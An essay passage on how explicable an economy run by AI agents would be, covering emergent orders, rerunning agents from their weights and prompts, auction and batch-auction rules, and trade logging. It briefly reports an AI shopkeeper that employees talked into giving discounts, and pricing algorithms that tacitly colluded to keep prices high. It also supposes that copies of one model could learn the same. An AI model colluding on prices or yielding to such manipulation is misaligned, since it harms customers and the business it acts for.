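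People didn't understand the economy before AI either. Kulveit and colleagues' example of a system that works is the coffee supply, which depends on farmers, shippers, baristas and many others. No drinker understands the whole chain, but each link has people who understand it and can object if something goes wrong. The cattle comparison is therefore more about influence than explanation, since a perfect account of the farm would be of little use to an animal that couldn't act on it.

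In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball describes both markets and neural networks as *emergent orders*, which arise from human action without anyone designing them. He argues that such orders are nearly always inscrutable and links this to Wolfram's irreducibility. He expects regulations that demand perfect explanations of neural networks to look worse over time.

The comparison between markets and neural networks has two weaknesses. First, how a system arose doesn't determine how much work it takes to predict. Ball counts crystals among the emergent orders, for example, and their regular structure is easy to describe. Second, markets and networks differ in what can be measured, which is what mattered to Hayek. As Ball notes, researchers can measure everything inside a neural network exactly, but nobody can do this for the people in a market. He expects careful engineering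 to make networks fairly or even very predictable, though perhaps never perfectly so.

### More agents, but agents that can be rerun

An economy run by AI agents would be harder to explain in some ways. Agents could far outnumber people, trade day and night, and use each other's outputs as inputs in long chains. Because one changed word can alter everything a model writes afterward, a small difference early in a chain could lead to different contracts at the end. Some agents would also do long serial calculations that nobody can shortcut.

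But AI agents also remove much of the obstacle that investigators faced in 2010. Anyone with an agent's weights, its prompt and the messages it received has the rule that was missing for the traders of May 6. They can rerun the market without the large sale, letting every agent respond afresh. With many reruns, with and without the sale, they could estimate how much more likely it made a crash, much as climate scientists estimate the effect of warming on heatwaves. Each rerun takes about as much computing as the original, so this would be more practical for an afternoon in one market than for a year of a whole economy.

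Experiments so far are small. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into giving discounts, and the saved messages showed how. The same year, Microsoft researchers built a simulated marketplace in which 100 agents bought on behalf of customers and 300 sold on behalf of businesses. All the models they tested strongly favored the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. That bias explains much about who made the sales, without anyone having to follow each negotiation. Newer models may not share this bias.

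Measured use of AI agents was still far from an AI-run economy. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through its commercial interface, while finance and online selling had much smaller shares.

AI traders built on similar models can make a market both easier to explain and less stable. If 1,000 independent traders each have an even chance of selling after a piece of news, usually between 470 and 530 will sell. If the traders are all copies of one model with the same prompt and the same information, nearly all of them may sell or nearly none. An investigator would then have one decision to explain instead of a thousand, but the price would swing much further.

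Copies of one model could also learn to avoid competing with one another. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple learning programs setting prices in a simulated market learned to keep them above the competitive level, although the programs weren't told to and couldn't communicate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both prices then gradually returned to the high level. The threat of retaliation explains the high prices, and the researchers found it by changing one factor and watching the result.

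Market rules can make some outcomes predictable without any reruns. In a *second-price auction*, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $100 to an agent. Bidding $90 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $90 and $100, in which case the agent loses an item it could have bought for less than $100. Bidding $110 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $100 and $110, in which case the agent pays more than the item is worth to it. Each agent therefore does best to bid what the item is worth to it, so the item should go to whoever values it most. This prediction assumes that agents pursue their own gain competently and don't collude, but it doesn't depend on how they work out their bids.

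Rules can also remove the reward for behavior that makes a market fragile. In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders over short intervals, such as a tenth of a second, and match each batch at a single price. Traders would then rarely gain from being a millisecond faster than others.

Investigators may not have access to complete logs of an AI-run economy. Regulators could study every E-mini trade because one exchange handled them all, but stock trading was spread over many venues, and in 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single record of all orders. A comparable record for AI agents would need their prompts, model versions and private instructions as well as their orders. Competing companies hold that information and have good commercial reasons to keep it secret.
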